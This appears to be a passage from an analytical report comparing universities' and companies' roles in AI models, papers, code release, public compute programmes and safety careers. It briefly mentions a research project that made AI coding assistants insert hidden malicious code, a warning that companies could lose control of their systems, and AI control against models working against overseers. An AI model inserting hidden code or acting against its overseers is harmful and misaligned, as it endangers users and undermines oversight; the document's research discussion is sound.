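The totals in the two latest editions of the AI Index suggest that Epoch has removed some older models:

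| Release years | Notable models, 2025 edition | Notable models, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 345 | 321 |
| 2021–2024 | 327 | 386 |

The total for 2018 alone fell from 51 to 37. Stanford HAI attributes differences between editions to Epoch adding models, which can't explain a decrease. A higher citation threshold could explain it, but so might other corrections. The totals don't show which sectors lost models.

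Academic work also tends to gain recognition late, since papers that introduce important designs can take years to become highly cited. The 2025 edition found no academic models among the 61 notable ones from 2024, but Stanford HAI warned readers not to conclude that universities had made none. By the next edition, the total for 2024 had grown to 98.

The count of one academic model for 2025 is therefore provisional too. Hardly any model from 2025 could have received 5,000 citations by February 2026, so nearly all the 2025 models included must have qualified in other ways.

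It would take a large revision to change the picture, however. Suppose Epoch adds $x$ academic or collaborative models for 2025 and no others. For these to reach even a quarter of the total,

$$\frac{6 + x}{95 + x} = \frac{1}{4}$$

which gives $x \approx 24$. The total for 2024 grew by 37 in a year, so 24 additions are possible, but nearly all of them would have to come from universities.

Besiroglu and colleagues provide a better check because they anticipated part of this problem. They noticed that many models that qualified only through wide use or a notable deployment, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, came from companies. They therefore dropped those two criteria and kept only models that set a new record, had historical importance or were highly cited. To count as highly cited, a model had to rank in the top 10% by citations among machine learning papers from the same five-year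 period, so newer models did not have to match the totals of older ones. They also did not use training cost as a criterion.

They still found that universities' share of large models fell from 65% to 10%. Epoch's current rules may exaggerate industry's share of notable models, but they can't have caused the shift among large ones. Looking only at large models can't have caused it either, since universities made most of those in the early 2010s. The result doesn't show how far universities' share has fallen among the three quarters of models that used less compute.

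### Who writes the papers

Stanford HAI counted papers using OpenAlex, which lists about 258,000 English-language AI publications from 2024. Academia produced 68.1% of them, government institutions 12.4%, industry 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%.

These shares leave out papers with unknown affiliations, which may be a large group. In the same data, 39.3% of papers from 2024 had no known country. If the same papers also lack a sector, papers known to be from universities make up about 41% of the total and those known to be from companies about 7%. Companies could then match universities only if they had written about 94% of the papers with no known sector, which is very unlikely.

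A count of all papers gives a minor conference paper the same weight as one that changes the field. Stanford HAI therefore also looks at the 100 most cited AI papers from each year. The 2025 edition gives this breakdown:

| Year | Universities only | Companies only | Universities and companies | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| 2022 | 27 | 19 | 35 | 17 |
| 2023 | 42 | 7 | 25 | 26 |

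The row for 2022 adds up to 98 because two papers had authors whose sector was unknown. In 2024, only six of the top 100 papers came from companies alone. Google contributed to seven, so it must have written at least one of them with outside researchers.

Simon Rodriguez, Tim Hwang and Rebecca Gelles of CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, found that universities were in an even stronger position. In their data, papers written only by university authors had made up a "stable majority" of the 100 most cited machine learning papers since 2010. Company papers were cited more on average, but companies' most cited work usually had university co-authors.

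Stanford HAI's figures do not show such a majority in any of the three years. The "Other" column may explain part of the difference, because it includes papers that universities wrote with governments or nonprofits. Adding the whole column to the universities' total would give them a majority in 2021 and 2023, but not in 2022. CSET's finding may also describe the 2010s better than the years since. In both sets of data, universities have a far larger part in the most cited papers than in notable models.

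### Why the two counts differ

Only a few organisations have enough money, and enough hardware in one place, to train one of the largest models. A few researchers can write a paper, often with little compute, and universities have many more such teams than companies do. In 2024, there were roughly 2,600 AI papers for every notable model.

One company's model can also lead to many university papers. After Google released BERT, academics could study it without paying to train a similar model themselves. The number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and its variants more than tripled from 2019 to 2021, reaching 65. If fifty university groups each write a paper about one company's model, the company accounts for the only model but almost none of the papers.

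A count of models leaves out most of what these fifty groups do, as well as theory, new ways of testing models, and university techniques such as Adam. A university can therefore contribute to nearly every notable model in a year without appearing in the count.

A count of papers misses research that companies don't publish. Stanford HAI partly attributes the fall in the number of most cited papers from companies to many company labs now publishing less often or giving fewer details. Industry's share of notable models continued to grow over the same period, so the fall is weak evidence that companies' research has become less important. The papers that companies publish can also contain little research. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed little but was among the most cited AI publications of 2023.

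## What the figures imply for university research, compute access and safety careers

Some people conclude from companies' share of the largest models that universities no longer matter much to this research. Others conclude that governments should give academics more computing power, or that researchers who worry about AI's dangers should work at companies. The company rankings in "Who is leading in AI?" can't establish whether any of these conclusions is right. Besiroglu and colleagues base their argument about universities and compute on the wider Epoch database, while most career advice relies on the general shift toward companies.

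### Whether universities still matter

The argument that universities are losing relevance rests on the fall in their share of large models from about 65% to 10%. Training a large model means splitting it across many chips, often with custom software, and people mostly learn this by doing it. Besiroglu and colleagues found that leading company papers on language processing often dealt with engineering problems such as memory use and training stability, while leading academic papers mostly did not. They expect universities to play a smaller part in improving these techniques and in checking the resulting models for faults.

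The prediction about checking is less certain, because researchers can test a model they didn't train, as the many academic papers on BERT show. But if academics can study only the models that companies choose to release, companies greatly influence what academics study.

The best reply is that universities are independent. Companies have good reasons to test their own models, since fixing faults makes a product more useful, and they can watch how a system behaves among millions of users. But Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that these incentives are strong enough, because customers and regulators find the risks hard to judge, some harms (such as a loss of trust in what people read online) fall on everyone, and a company that stops to run more tests may lose its lead. They cite a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, after which one of its authors at Google reportedly lost their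 job. A professor with tenure is less likely to be dismissed for publishing such work.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look. Researchers who expected trouble then avoided some projects. This is one anonymous account of one company, but it describes a bias that nobody could detect by reading the published papers.

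### How much more code academics release

Besiroglu and colleagues also tried to measure openness. They took a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers (a caption gives 519), picked out the 94 that presented new models, and found that the authors had released their code for 69 of them (73%).

The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of an outcome. The factors were the share of authors from companies, the number of authors and the year. If an outcome has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$. Among papers with only academic authors, 81.4% came with code, apparently 35 out of 43, so the odds were

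$$\frac{0.814}{1 - 0.814} \approx 4.38$$

In the regression, going from no company authors to only company authors multiplies the odds by $e^{-1.52} \approx 0.219$. For a paper written entirely by company researchers, that gives odds of about 0.96 and a probability of

$$\frac{0.96}{1 + 0.96} \approx 49\%$$

Company teams released code for 49% of their papers, compared with 81.4% for academic papers. The paper's text describes company teams as "about 32% less likely" to release code, but 32 is the gap in percentage points, and the relative difference is 40%.

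The data support the claim that company teams release code less often (p = 0.035), but with only 94 papers, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The estimate's standard error of 0.719 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.90 for the multiplier. If the academic rate is exactly 81.4%, the rate for all-company papers could be anywhere from 19% to 80%.

Whether a paper released code depended more on its year than on its sector. The odds were over eight times as high for papers from 2021 as for those from the regression's baseline year. Code-sharing habits were changing so fast that these results are a poor guide to 2026, especially since the leading companies have become more secretive about their models. The sample also leaves out models that companies never described at the conference, so it probably understates how much companies withhold.

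### Public computing power

The case for public computing starts with the fivefold gap in hardware speed at NeurIPS 2021. If academics avoid large models because they can't afford the chips, governments can help by providing the chips.

Besiroglu and colleagues don't want governments to hand out computing power for just any AI research. They would give priority to work that companies have little commercial reason to do:

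- Testing large models and working out how they function internally, which researchers call interpretability.
- Making models safer and more secure.
- Building open models for neglected problems, such as tropical diseases or languages with few speakers online.
- Trying risky ideas from other academic fields.

They also want support for projects that share trained models. One example is BigScience, an international collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM with help from a French public computing organisation.

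Britain has a public scheme called the AI Research Resource, and the United States has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. That month, NSF announced $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will coordinate the scheme and support its users, while government, universities and companies supply the computing. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a $100 million programme to fund regional hubs, ten at first. The programme's total funding is about what Anthropic spent on compute each day in the third quarter of 2026.

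The pilot's hardware was equivalent to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by CSET's estimate. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million at the end of 2025, about 350 times as many. OpenAI used half of its compute to serve customers, but the other half was still about 170 times the pilot's. Donations have done little to narrow the gap. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had pledged a million H100-hours to the pilot. That would keep 114 chips busy for a year, while OpenAI's chips could do the same work in about 35 minutes.

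AI projects also got only part of the pilot's capacity. CSET put their total allocation at 3.2e24 FLOP, which all the pilot's machines could perform in about ten days at top speed. At the speeds large training runs usually reach, the total is closer to 1.0–1.6e24 FLOP. That would be enough to train Meta's LLaMA 65B two or three times, but less than a tenth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

A university group can do useful research with far less compute, however. Even if all 900 teams had shared that allocation equally, each would have had about 1.4e21 FLOP, assuming the hardware ran at 40% of its top speed. That is more than the original experiments used for all but one of the academic techniques on Barnett's list. Public computing on this scale can therefore support the kind of work that universities have contributed to recent models, although it leaves little compute for failed attempts.

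New supercomputers will help researchers get access to compute. Horizon, an NSF-funded supercomputer in Texas, began serving researchers in November 2026 (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). But the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of researchers who need such machines and hardware costs are both rising faster than public investment.

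NAIRR also supports much more than safety research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features five projects, of which one identifies crop pests, one plans cancer treatment and one tests whether AI systems can untie knots. The other two are closer to the work Besiroglu and colleagues prioritize. One found ways to make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and the other, the National Deep Inference Fabric, will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. NSF chose these five as showcases, so they don't indicate how NAIRR divides its computing power overall.

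### Access to companies' models

More chips won't let academics examine a model that a company keeps private, so Besiroglu and colleagues recommended structured access, in which outsiders study a model under controlled conditions while the company keeps the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, and Meta with OPT-175B. Such programmes had no standard rules, and the researchers suggested that NAIRR could help write them. The rules would have to prevent misuse without blocking serious research, and ensure that access didn't go only to well-connected universities.

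The alternative to structured access is to release a model's weights, its learned parameters, so that anyone can run and modify it. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio said that his group uses open models for safety research, but that nobody can stop other users from removing a model's safeguards once they have the weights. Structured access avoids that problem, but the company decides who can study the model and what they can examine.

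Besiroglu and colleagues therefore also recommend outside audits, in which independent experts check a company's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. They propose a task force to work out how to run and pay for them. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, now test some frontier models for dangerous abilities, as do government institutes.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, thinks this is far from enough. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. Benton proposes three measures that would not require universities to own more chips: companies would report incidents and near misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let independent assessors check them against minimum standards.

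### The case for companies, universities and nonprofits

Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, but that figure covers all AI work, so it can't show where safety researchers are in short supply.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, rates some safety jobs at these companies among the most useful anywhere. Staff there may have better models, more compute, more information and stronger colleagues than outsiders. But the article advises against most other jobs at frontier companies unless the applicant has great trust in the leadership, because those jobs mainly speed up the development of more powerful AI.

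Another attraction of working at a company is influence. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher about to join a company safety team, points out that safety research done outside a company helps only if the people who build a model read and act on it. Inside the company, a manager has the job of persuading them to use it.

A company's compute doesn't always reach its safety researchers. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its compute to a team working on controlling very advanced AI. Several senior members left in 2024, reportedly in part because the team never got it, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Some company employees also report having little more access to models than academics, although David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models.

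Universities can't easily compete on scale. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, said academic computer science "is not structured to support" training runs with over 100,000 chips and a dedicated team of engineers. But universities can offer more freedom to choose a question, and PhD programmes that teach students to judge which questions are worth asking. Universities also have more credibility with outsiders. Transformer argues that by building a separate community with little formal review, safety researchers lost some of the public trust that scientists enjoy.

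Many safety researchers find academic publishing too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years" at the frontier. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, said people who expect human-level AI within two years don't want to spend their time writing papers. He felt fairly free of commercial pressure as a researcher at OpenAI between 2018 and 2023, but suspects that would be harder now.

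Nonprofits can work quickly and have no product to sell, but they depend on a small group of donors. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has put over $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so some of the advice about where to work comes from organisations it funds. Many nonprofit researchers are also friends or former colleagues of people at the companies they assess.

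### Bengio's call to leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work at the companies isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes the stronger claim that most company safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling".

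Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, since he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed over $200 million to it, about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in two days. People who move to LawZero will probably have to do research that needs much less compute than a frontier company has.

The usual argument for staying at an AI company is that if careful people leave, less careful people will replace them. According to Benton, many safety researchers at the companies feel trapped by this reasoning. It assumes that careful people can change what a company does, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI's safety staff did not get the compute they were promised, but 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credits current OpenAI employees with winning clarifications and commitments about the company's political activities.

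Insiders can at least speak up. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the whole industry, and important colleagues who stayed endorsed the warning publicly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

### What different research needs

Much of this disagreement depends on the kind of research:

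| What the researcher needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| A company's training runs or internal systems | Studying how a behaviour develops while a frontier model trains; testing safeguards before release |
| Use of a frontier model | Testing for dangerous abilities |
| A model with open weights | Much interpretability research |
| No large model | Mathematical theory |

Only the work in the top row usually requires a job at a company or an unusually close arrangement with one. Companies' dominance in large models is a good reason to do that work there, but it matters little for theory. Interpretability is harder to classify because it increasingly uses a lot of compute, and open models may lack abilities that the best closed ones have.

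Ideas also move between sectors. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model working against its overseers, and companies later adopted it. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* concludes that most promising approaches to safety began outside the frontier companies.

### The effect of one more researcher

Even when research does need a frontier model, a company's share of large models can't show how much good one more researcher would do there. The share reflects what everyone at the company has already produced. Someone choosing a job needs to know what would change if they took it:

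$$\text{added value} = v \times (1 - r)$$

Here $v$ is the value of the work, and $r$ is the fraction of that value the employer would get anyway by hiring someone else.

Suppose a safety job at a company is worth 5 units a year because of the better models, and one at a nonprofit is worth 1. If the company's second choice would do the job 90% as well, taking it adds only 0.5. If the nonprofit would otherwise leave its post empty, taking that job adds the full 1. But if the company's second choice would do only half as well, the company job adds 2.5 and is the better option. The company's share of large models is the same in both cases. (This leaves out what the second choice would do instead, which could also be valuable.)

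Estimates of $r$ differ. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* reports that far more people want to join company safety teams than those teams can hire, which suggests a high $r$. 80,000 Hours gives replaceability less weight. It reasons that a job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest companies are short of talent. Both could be right, since a company may struggle to find engineers and still have plenty of good applicants for its safety team.

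The value $v$ can also be negative. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models easier to control but also more useful, which may have sped up the development of more powerful ones. One anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours considers this kind of harm small, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021 and one more would add only 1/6,000. But that estimate assumes every researcher has an average effect, and a few techniques, such as the Transformer, have mattered far more than the rest.
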